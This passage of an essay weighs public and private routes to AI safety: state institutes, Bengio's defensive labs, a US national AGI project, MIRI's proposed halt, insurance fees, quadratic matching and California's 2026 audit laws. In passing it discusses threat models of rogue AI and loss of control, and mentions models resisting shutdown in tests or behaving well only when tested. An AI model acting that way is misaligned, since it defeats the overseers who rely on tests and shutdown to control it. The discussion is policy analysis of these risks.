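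Companies have much more reason to fund research that improves their products than tests their products might fail. A public funder who wants to add to what companies already do could therefore start with safety work that doesn't improve products, such as these tests. But some of the most important safety problems are hard to separate from product improvement. Funding that research and publishing the results may speed up the race the state is worried about, while companies left to do it alone will study the parts that help them sell products. A funder could reasonably judge such grants one at a time, by asking whether a company would have paid for the work anyway and how much the results would help somebody build a more powerful system.

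### What a state can do that a donor can't

None of this requires the government to do research itself. It could fund universities and private groups, as Britain's Alignment Project does. The case for public institutes depends on government powers that donors lack.

A legislature can require a company to hand over a model for examination. This matters most for companies with something to hide, because they are the least likely to volunteer. AISI and its American counterpart don't have this power yet, so for now they rely on companies' cooperation much as METR does, though they have more prestige and can complain to a minister. A law could also give private testers the same access.

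Governments also hold secrets that some tests require. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which of its answers are correct, and people who know that generally can't discuss it with a charity. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky writes that governments are often better than companies at protecting information from determined thieves. His most important practical suggestion is that governments gather intelligence on how far AI has advanced in other countries, which he thinks could prevent a race that starts only because one country overestimates another's progress.

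Secrecy weakens the economic argument for public funding, which is that taxpayers should pay for safety research because everyone can use the results. If an institute classifies its results, other countries and most researchers can't use them or check them for mistakes. This matters less for tests of a model's weapons knowledge, where a short public verdict may be enough, than for alignment methods, which are of little use unless developers everywhere can adopt them.

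Elections give governments a third power, the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Researchers may be able to estimate how likely a system is to cause a disaster, but they can't determine by experiment how much risk is acceptable. If a company decides that a 1% chance of catastrophe is worth taking, the people it endangers can't vote out its board. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the risk thresholds now used for safety-critical and military systems to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. It notes that governments haven't agreed on similar thresholds for AI, and argues that the acceptable level of harm to human life should be decided through democratic deliberation.

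Voters can remove a government, but only their own, so a British voter has no say in what risks the US government accepts from an American company. This argument is also about who should set the threshold for acceptable risk, and Parliament could do that while leaving a private laboratory to measure the risk.

Public institutes also have trouble hiring, and even an institute with the legal right to inspect any model would need people who knew what to look for. Baum (2016), in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wanted more technical safety research and more government involvement, but he noted that salaries at private AI companies deterred experts from public service. He thought this left governments with little capacity to make good AI policy.

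### Four military technologies

The best-known historical argument for public safety bodies comes from Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), published by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School. They expected AI to change national security at least as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, so they looked at how the American government had handled those four technologies. In each case officials had to trade safety against performance, and they handled some risks better than others.

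Allen and Chan found that safety improved in all four cases when the government created formal safety organisations and gave them adequate resources. These resources included money, materials, talented staff, and enough authority and access to win arguments with other parts of the government. They recommended that the United States consider setting up research organisations to promote safety across both government and commercial AI. They also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to have their own AI safety bodies, and DARPA to fund research on fail-safe technology.

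Safety improved in all four cases, which is some evidence that safety bodies help, especially since the technologies are so different. But it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Governments often create safety bodies after an accident, when engineers, companies and the public are all newly worried, and safety might have improved anyway. For example, Blomquist and colleagues describe how the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to safety improvements in the United States. Isolating the effect of a safety body would require a similar technology that had a similar accident but got no such body, and the four cases don't include one.

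The cases also differ from superintelligence in two important ways. The American armed forces were closely involved with all four technologies, often as developer or main customer, so officials could change a design by changing an order. In AI, private companies lead, and Allen and Chan noted that private funding far exceeded the government's. People could also learn from accidents with the earlier technologies, as when engineers examine a crashed aircraft to improve the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI system that caused human extinction.

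Even taken at face value, the finding supports only government bodies with real resources and authority. It also doesn't show that research was what helped, since an organisation with the authority to win bureaucratic fights could have improved safety mainly by making others follow its rules. Allen and Chan had three goals, the first of which was to preserve American technological leadership. Managing catastrophic risk was another, and alongside their advice on it they proposed heavy military investment in defeating other countries' AI. This mixture of caution and competition makes Karnofsky nervous.

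### Who asked for public money

People who disagreed about the danger had asked for public money before this study. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest argument in a 2016 comment to the White House, one of those that MIRI reprinted. He described a "virtuous cycle" in which AI research produces valuable systems, and the money they earn pays for more research. Work on safety, ethics and policy doesn't earn money this way, so it runs short of funds even when the public badly needs it. He asked for more funding for many topics, including how to build systems that accept correction, see what goes on inside them, and verify their behaviour mathematically.

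Aguirre thought that many academic groups, like companies, focused on other things. If he was right, general research grants wouldn't be enough, and a funder would have to name the problems it wanted people to work on. Toivanen, by contrast, advised giving universities money with almost no conditions.

Goodfellow, AAAI and Karnofsky also favoured public funding, though Karnofsky warned against increasing spending on making AI more capable. Bengio's Senate testimony of July 2023, which he revised as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, argued for both regulation and public investment in research. Researchers have an obvious interest in getting research money, but few other proposals have had support from a company scientist, a sceptical professional society and a large private donor, probably because grants don't restrict anyone.

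### Bengio's laboratories

Bengio's article goes well beyond grants. It proposes a network of laboratories in several democracies that would study how to defend humanity against a rogue AI. By this he means a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human gave it those goals. He wants this "Plan B" because he doubts that regulation will be enough. Some countries will have weak rules, and some people will break them. He thinks the defenders would need superhuman AI of their own, because a rogue AI might be smarter than any person.

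The laboratories would be non-profit and independent of any government, but governments would provide most of the money. Bengio rules out for-profit laboratories because investors would push for market share and want to keep discoveries from competitors, and state laboratories because a government might use a powerful AI to dominate other countries or its political opponents at home. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the network, set its safety standards and perhaps pool its computers and some of its funding. Its rules would forbid members from using the technology for military or economic dominance. A laboratory that happened to discover something useful in medicine, for example, would share it with outside researchers and companies.

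Research on defences would stay secret, because a rogue AI with internet access could read anything the laboratories published. In comments to an American advisory committee on AI, Bengio compared the laboratories to academic ones whose classified work circulates only within the network. He expects they would share some safety methods with all countries, including non-members.

He wants several laboratories so that if one member country became a dictatorship, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have similarly powerful systems with which to respond. In Barrett's scheme, a successful defence may be a single best effort, which several teams are more likely to achieve, but keeping control of their AI systems is a weakest-link problem, and each new laboratory is another place where it could go wrong. The network therefore makes sense if one good defensive AI can defeat one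 rogue AI of the same strength. If attack is much easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases, adding laboratories could increase the danger.

Bengio accepts that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is sure to stay safe, and that the defensive systems could themselves go rogue. The proposal goes beyond safety research, because its laboratories would have to keep up with the companies in building powerful AI. Someone who wants governments to fund alignment research but thinks nobody should build superintelligence would have to reject much of it.

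It is also unclear how independent the laboratories could be if governments paid most of their bills. Bengio wants the members to negotiate the funding together, so that no single government sets the terms. But the government of the country hosting a laboratory could still seize its staff and computers in a crisis. His main protection against this is that the other laboratories would have comparably powerful AI, which would be true only while they all shared their progress and none got far ahead.

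## The case for putting the state in charge of development

Bengio's laboratories would have to keep up with the companies, and some people in the field think no safety programme can succeed under that condition. While private firms compete, the pace of their competition determines how long researchers have to solve alignment, and a bigger budget doesn't give them more time. A government could give them more time by taking over development or stopping it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to take over. MIRI wants governments to stop development.

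### A national project

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*.

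*Situational Awareness* predicted in its chapter "IV. The Project" that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government's relationship with the AI companies would be something like the Pentagon's with Boeing. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for the computers.

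Aschenbrenner's main argument is about theft. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anybody who copies them has the model. He doubts that a private company could protect its weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, and he thinks only a government can provide all that. Theft matters for safety as well as for military advantage, because a company's precautions achieve little if a thief runs the stolen copy without any.

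Aschenbrenner also argues that a government project could give developers more time for safety work. Suppose the best American company is two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of another American company. Its safety team sees warning signs and wants six months to investigate. If the company waits, its domestic rival will overtake it well before the investigation ends. If the two companies have merged, they can wait six months and still be eighteen months ahead of China. He calls this spending some of the lead, and writes in Situational Awareness that the difference between a two-year and a two-month lead could easily be decisive.

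The argument depends on how large the merged project's lead is. AISI found that open-weight models, which any government can download, are only months behind the leading models in hacking skill, so nobody is two years ahead in that skill at least. A merged project with a rival four months behind would face much the same pressure as the companies do now.

Aschenbrenner doesn't expect a treaty to remove that pressure. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated gained little. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, cheating could let a country win outright. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

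Under this plan, researchers from the merged companies would do the technical safety work, and officials would direct it. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the most important of these officials. He gives outside groups no particular role, and a non-profit such as METR would presumably need security clearances even to see the models.

He isn't confident that the government would do this well. He recalls that the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, started badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months and at first got only $6,000, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He still thinks a slow government is a better choice than start-ups under commercial pressure.

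Others doubt the timetable or the comparison with the bomb. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms and have kept their military superiority without nationalising them. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* adds that the US government started the bomb project and understood the science, whereas AI was developed by companies. Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, reports that the White House has nonetheless likened its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and notes that today's main figures are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest.

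Those conflicts are one reason some people want the state to take over. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Aschenbrenner wouldn't put it that way, but he also thinks it's reckless to leave a decisive weapon to chief executives and non-profit boards.

### Brakes for a national project

Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anybody had worked out how such a project should run. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) tried to work this out by interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, but notes that it might not need to nationalise any companies to do so. The Defense Production Act may let a president require companies to accept defence contracts, and may let the president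 control who gets the computers. Others dispute how far those powers extend.

Most of her seven safety features are meant to get bad news to somebody who can stop the work. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to justify a pause. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. An employee who thought the project was taking too much risk could argue the case anonymously through a representative.

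Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would need positive evidence at set checkpoints that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them, with internal auditors checking both. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a division to follow foreign projects and prepare for diplomacy, a programme to develop ways to verify international agreements, and limits on how much of the research AI systems may do.

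Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will work. That recreates some of the variety that many private donors could provide, although every team would still answer to the same leaders. The board's veto matters most when a rival is close behind, which is also when a government that started the project to win a race will least want to accept it. She recognises this danger and asks leaders to keep open the option of giving up on building AGI quickly.

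### How MIRI lost faith in its own research

MIRI reached its view of governments after years of trying to solve the technical problem itself. From 2013 it concentrated on the theory of how reasoning agents work. In 2017 it added a more engineering-heavy programme and made that its main focus. Developers train today's models by adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the output improves, so nobody designs the reasoning of the resulting system. MIRI wanted to find another way to build AI, so that people could understand its workings from the start. It kept most of this research secret.

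In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. But he thought that alignment researchers faced a deadline and that MIRI was moving too slowly to meet it.

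MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and didn't find one. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". Then OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which impressed some of MIRI's researchers more than they had expected. Most of the researchers took part in a poll that autumn, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away.

The same events made MIRI more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME*, and readers took it more seriously than he and his colleagues had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

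MIRI began to change its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. It explained that it had less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act. It still thought a political solution very unlikely, but it knew of no plan with better odds. That December, MIRI (2024) took a firmer position, writing that alignment research, its own and everybody else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

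Forbidding all the most powerful AI systems departs from MIRI's 2016 advice against broad regulation, but it is consistent with the reason for that advice, which was that nobody knew enough to write good rules. Officials can forbid these systems without knowing what makes an AI system safe.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities, thought research was still what MIRI did best, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as on safety standards. A commenter on the announcement estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds. The commenter pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. Another reader of the announcement predicted that it would win little political influence and put people off technical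 research.

MIRI's experience is some evidence that a private group can have steady support and still fail at the central problem. A lack of money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter. The lesson for other groups depends on which of Soares's three explanations is right. If his team carried out a good idea badly, another team could succeed. If the theory was wrong, funders should back people with different theories. If the problem is too hard for the time available, a government laboratory would probably fail too.

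The failure of MIRI's project is weaker evidence against private research as a whole. MIRI's leaders think that most other researchers avoid the hard part of the problem, but they thought so before their project failed. Their experience also gives no reason to expect civil servants to do better research. They turned to governments for more time, which donors cannot provide.

### A halt and an international laboratory

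Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the public. Its central claim is that if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in MIRI, 2025). Someone who believes this has no reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, or a government project to a private one.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how MIRI's governance team would like a halt to happen. Governments would first build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work quickly. Computer chips are the obvious place to start, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced ones. Governments would use the switch once they had the political will, and the halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could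 resume safely, possibly decades later. Barnett and Scher also rated the risks of a halt against those of three alternatives.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

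The ratings are the judgement of people who already favoured a halt, and they apply only to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, among its drawbacks.

It is less clear who would do alignment research during a halt. Barnett and Scher expect a more mature field to do it but don't say who would employ the researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt it with their present abilities. They would rather find ways to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people. The governments that had signed the agreement would direct the immediate technical work, which would be to monitor chips and verify that countries were complying.

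*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), written for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, proposes that governments set up a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Scientists from all the member countries would study how to control powerful AI at a secure site on an isolated network. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which Miotti estimates is about the size of ChatGPT. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold a hundred times higher, and only required companies above it to report to the government. MAGIC or a regulator it had approved would supervise somewhat smaller models, and most AI work would carry on as before.

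Companies above a lower threshold would have to prove that their systems were safe. Miotti contrasts this with the companies' voluntary safety policies. Under those policies, development continues until a tester finds a danger, and a company may break its own policy if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for stopping AI development in an emergency, and would run regular drills to time how long stopping took.

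The main attraction of Miotti's plan is that MAGIC's researchers would have no competitor to hurry them. But unlike Bengio's network, the plan includes no second laboratory to respond if the first lost control of its AI. World leaders, advised by MAGIC's researchers, would decide when MAGIC could build more powerful AI, so the plan could eventually lead to the superintelligence that MIRI wants nobody to build in anything like today's world.

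Halting superintelligence development has become less of a fringe idea. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that a majority of respondents in a September 2026 poll wanted development to stop immediately. The column opposes a complete stop and calls for the president to direct the Genesis Mission towards curing cancer.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a national project: that the first country with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions make a race disastrous for the country that starts it.

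A government that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has good reason to attack first. It might hack or bomb the rival's data centres and hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this: the rival doesn't realise what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can still win. The first contradicts the assumptions, and a project this size would be very hard to hide. The third requires a close race, which is bad for safety. Aschenbrenner needs a long lead so that researchers have time, but the longer the lead, the more reason China has to attack. He himself expects the temptation to strike first to be tremendous.

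If the project survives that long, its own government could lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is. They point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control.

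Even a system that obeyed its operators would give them enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, especially since a race requires speed and secrecy. Aschenbrenner argues that the US armed forces could already seize power, and that the constitution and courts have restrained them for centuries. He trusts these institutions more than a company's board, which is a fair point against private development. But his argument is less reassuring if the system could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an illegal order.

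Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Invented scores for the United States, where higher is better, illustrate this.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that made each country more confident that the other would hold back could end the race. If winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is better than holding back whatever China does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and more trust would not end the race. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner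 is about how much winning alone is worth. He thinks a democracy that won could use its lead to make the world safe, while Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably lose control of the system or its own democracy.

Their solution requires countries to be able to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This seems optimistic, since companies use large stocks of similar chips both to train models and to serve customers. The evidence that China would talk is a little stronger. A memo from MIRI, updated in October 2026, collects statements since 2017 in which Chinese officials and prominent figures express willingness to engage on AI governance, though accepting inspectors would be a much bigger commitment than talking.

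The same three dangers apply, less severely, to an international laboratory such as MAGIC or to a halt. Countries outside MAGIC would have reason to fear whoever controlled it. MAGIC could also lose control of its own system, though it could take more care without a race. A halt avoids building the dangerous system, but members might have to threaten a country that broke the agreement, and governments would gain new powers to inspect and forbid AI development.

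*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a treaty banning superintelligence development would give governments little new power. They already ban chemical weapons and regulate many other things, so forbidding one more research programme would hardly change what a state can do. The treaty would bind governments too, so no ruler would get a superintelligence out of it. And because frontier training now needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity, inspectors could enforce the ban without searching people's homes.

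This is a good answer for as long as training needs that much hardware. The supplement concedes that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop, if chips and algorithms keep improving, but says that governments needn't let this happen. To prevent it, governments would also have to restrict research on chips and algorithms, including work in universities and in companies that have no interest in superintelligence.

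## Arrangements that combine private research with public money and law

In 2025 and 2026, governments paid outside researchers to work on alignment and wrote rules under which private auditors would check developers. Both measures leave the technical work to private organisations and academics, and governments have so far stopped well short of taking over or halting AI development. Other people have proposed more ambitious combinations, including one in which developers would pay for the risks they create and the government would spend the money on safety research.

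### A shared fund for alignment research

AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research outside government in any country. The fund began with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Canada's AI safety institute offered up to $1 million for Canadian research, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits worth up to £5 million, according to CIFAR (2025), the research organisation that handled Canada's share.

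By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other contributors included Anthropic, Microsoft and the Australian government. The first round supported 60 projects, which works out at about £450,000 each.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the selection. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a "research sponsor", according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the final versions.

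About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the shortlisting stage, for which the guidance allowed one week. Critics complained that private grantmakers relied on superficial markers, but staff at a public institute who have to sort 800 proposals in a week will be tempted to do the same.

According to *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), successful applicants receive between £50,000 and £1 million and can also get computing resources, investment from private funders and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers. The advice partly answers Wentworth's complaint that public funders understand nothing about alignment, since AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The private investment fits less well with the economic case for public money, because investors may want to charge for what the researchers find.

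The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers have interpreted these questions broadly. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what changes if its designers make it forget things.

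Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to part of the model can speed up training and improve performance. Developers would pay for faster training, so this project shows how hard it is to separate safety research from product improvement.

The best objection to the Alignment Project is that researchers can't rely on it. AISI had said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. By August it was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who leaves a secure field for alignment needs funding that lasts longer than one grant, and so do her students. Private donors can disappear too, as FTX did, so researchers probably need both public and private funders.

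The fund also depends on voluntary contributions, and AISI's published list of contributors doesn't include Google, Meta or xAI. All three can read whatever the researchers publish whether or not they contribute, so the free-rider problem arises again, and a voluntary fund can do little about it.

### Making developers pay

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that anyone who wants to train a model above a certain size should first have to pay a fee to a government insurer, which would cover disasters too large for private insurance. Developers couldn't pay for the damage from such disasters, so the fee would charge them for the risk in advance.

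The fee would depend on how likely a disaster was and how much harm it would do. For example, suppose experts think a training run of a given size has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the developer would pay about that much. A developer that could show its next model was safer would pay less.

A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster. Trout would estimate the probabilities by surveying experts every year or so, including developers, who know things about their systems that officials don't. Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would encourage honest answers by paying respondents under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted.

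Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a certain disaster is above 1%. Each expert answers yes or no and predicts what share of the others will say yes. If the average prediction is 15% and 30% say yes, then yes was more common than predicted, and the people who chose it earn a bonus. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the answer is yes will usually expect more yeses than other people do, so she expects to earn more by saying yes. This gives her a reason to be honest only if she expects most of the others to be honest.

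Trout would therefore choose independent experts as most of the respondents. He would also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, or pay very large rewards for honesty. He would fine developers that coordinated their answers and reward people who reported them.

The method pays people for reporting what they believe, but honest answers can still be wrong, and there is no series of past extinctions to check them against. If most experts make the same mistake, the fee will reflect it. Wentworth thinks the average alignment researcher has poor judgement, so he would presumably expect the survey to reward companies for research that impresses average researchers. If the government priced extinction in the same way, with eight billion lives at stake, even a very small probability would produce a fee that no company could pay, and the agency would in effect be deciding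 whether to allow the training run.

Trout's proposed fee could also share a fault he criticises in the American government's insurance scheme for nuclear power. That scheme set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. If the fee depended on nothing else, a company could not lower it by taking more precautions. To reward care, the survey would have to cover each company's precautions as well as the size of its models.

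### Matching the contributions

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, and let the developers decide which projects received it. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, each developer would contribute to the ones it liked, and the government would add to those contributions. The amount would follow a rule called quadratic financing, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl published in 2019. If *n* developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the project receives

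total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and the government pays the difference between this total and what the developers gave.

Suppose ten companies give $1 million each. The square root of a million is 1,000, so the ten roots add up to 10,000, and 10,000 squared is 100 million. The project receives $100 million, of which the government pays $90 million. If a single company gives the whole $10 million instead, squaring the square root gives $10 million again. The government adds nothing, because a project that only one company will pay for looks like a private benefit.

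The rule discourages free-riding. In the earlier example, a $60 million project would save each of ten companies $20 million. Under quadratic financing, each company needs to give only $600,000, because the rule multiplies ten equal contributions by ten. If one company keeps its $600,000, the total falls to $48.6 million, so the project can't go ahead as planned and that company risks losing its $20 million saving.

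More generally, the rule leads self-interested companies to fund a project up to the point where further funding stops being worthwhile for them as a group. Call the project's total funding *F*. An extra dollar from company *i*, which has contributed *c*ᵢ, raises *F* by √*F* ÷ √*c*ᵢ dollars. The company keeps contributing until its last dollar brings it exactly a dollar's worth of benefit, and at that point each extra dollar in the project is worth √*c*ᵢ ÷ √*F* to it. The square roots of all the contributions add up to √*F*, so these values add up to 1, which means the companies together value the last dollar of funding at exactly one dollar.

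This calculation counts only benefits to the companies, so without the fee it would leave out other people who might die in a catastrophe. The fee is meant to correct that by falling when research makes a disaster less likely, which turns some of the public's benefit into a benefit to the companies. The calculation also assumes that companies ignore the cost of the matching money, although it comes out of their fees.

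Quadratic financing is easy to cheat. A company that splits a contribution among *n* false names multiplies the total by *n*, so $10 million spread across 100 shell companies would draw $990 million from the government. Officials could probably prevent this in the AI industry, because few companies train frontier models and the government knows who they are.

Collusion between real companies is harder to stop. Suppose ten companies each have a research project that is useful only to them. If each puts $1 million into its own project, nobody gets any matching money. If instead each gives $100,000 to all ten projects, every company still spends $1 million, but every project receives $10 million. The government pays $90 million of the $100 million total, for projects that each benefit only one company. From outside, this looks the same as ten companies sensibly supporting one another's research.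 Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against fraud and collusion, but he doesn't design them.

The government would also need a cap, because the formula sets no limit on what it must pay. It could, for example, shrink every match in the same proportion. If the ten companies above were entitled to $90 million and the government had only $45 million, the project would get $55 million in total. The cap limits how much dishonest companies can take from taxpayers, but the money they do take then comes from honest projects, and each honest contribution attracts a smaller match. In this example, an extra dollar from one company adds about $5.50 to the project with the cap, compared with $10 without it.

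No government has tried anything like this for AI safety. Trout thinks the theory is sound but says both the survey method and the matching rule need more testing. AISI could test the matching rule alone by applying it to a small part of a future fund and seeing whether the companies that haven't contributed join.

### Regulatory markets

In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments create a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey it. The regulators would compete for customers by finding cheaper and better ways to meet the government's targets.

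The government might set a maximum rate of fatal crashes for self-driving cars. One regulator might inspect its clients' software, while another might monitor their cars on the road. Officials could compare the resulting crash rates without having to know beforehand which approach was better. They would need to understand the technology well enough to set the limit and check the figures, but not as well as they would to write detailed rules themselves.

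Companies would prefer a lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to take licences away from regulators whose clients miss the targets. This should work for car crashes, which happen often enough to measure, but much less well for extinction, because a careless regulator's record would look as good as a careful one's until the extinction happened. The government could choose a substitute target, such as how often a model resists shutdown in tests, but a system that behaves well only during tests would meet that target too.

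### The audit laws of 2026

California came close to trying a regulatory market. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models as acceptably safe. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

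Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version would have created a state commission to write audit standards, including a higher one for developers who wanted to exceed the legal minimum. That proposal was also dropped.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text of the California bill that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The criteria must cover technical skill and independence. A designated organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Each year, it must report its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature.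 The agency must also develop procedures for withdrawing the designation.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary. If somebody sues a developer, the court may consider that an audit met one of the standards the agency identified, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to seek an audit than under the early version, but that version's presumption would have protected a careless developer that found a lenient certifier.

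A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of AI companies' compliance with California law must first join a public register, according to the statute in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine systems they helped to build, or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the client for a year afterwards, but the final law doesn't. Each report must list what the auditor couldn't check, including any gaps in access to the company's systems. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

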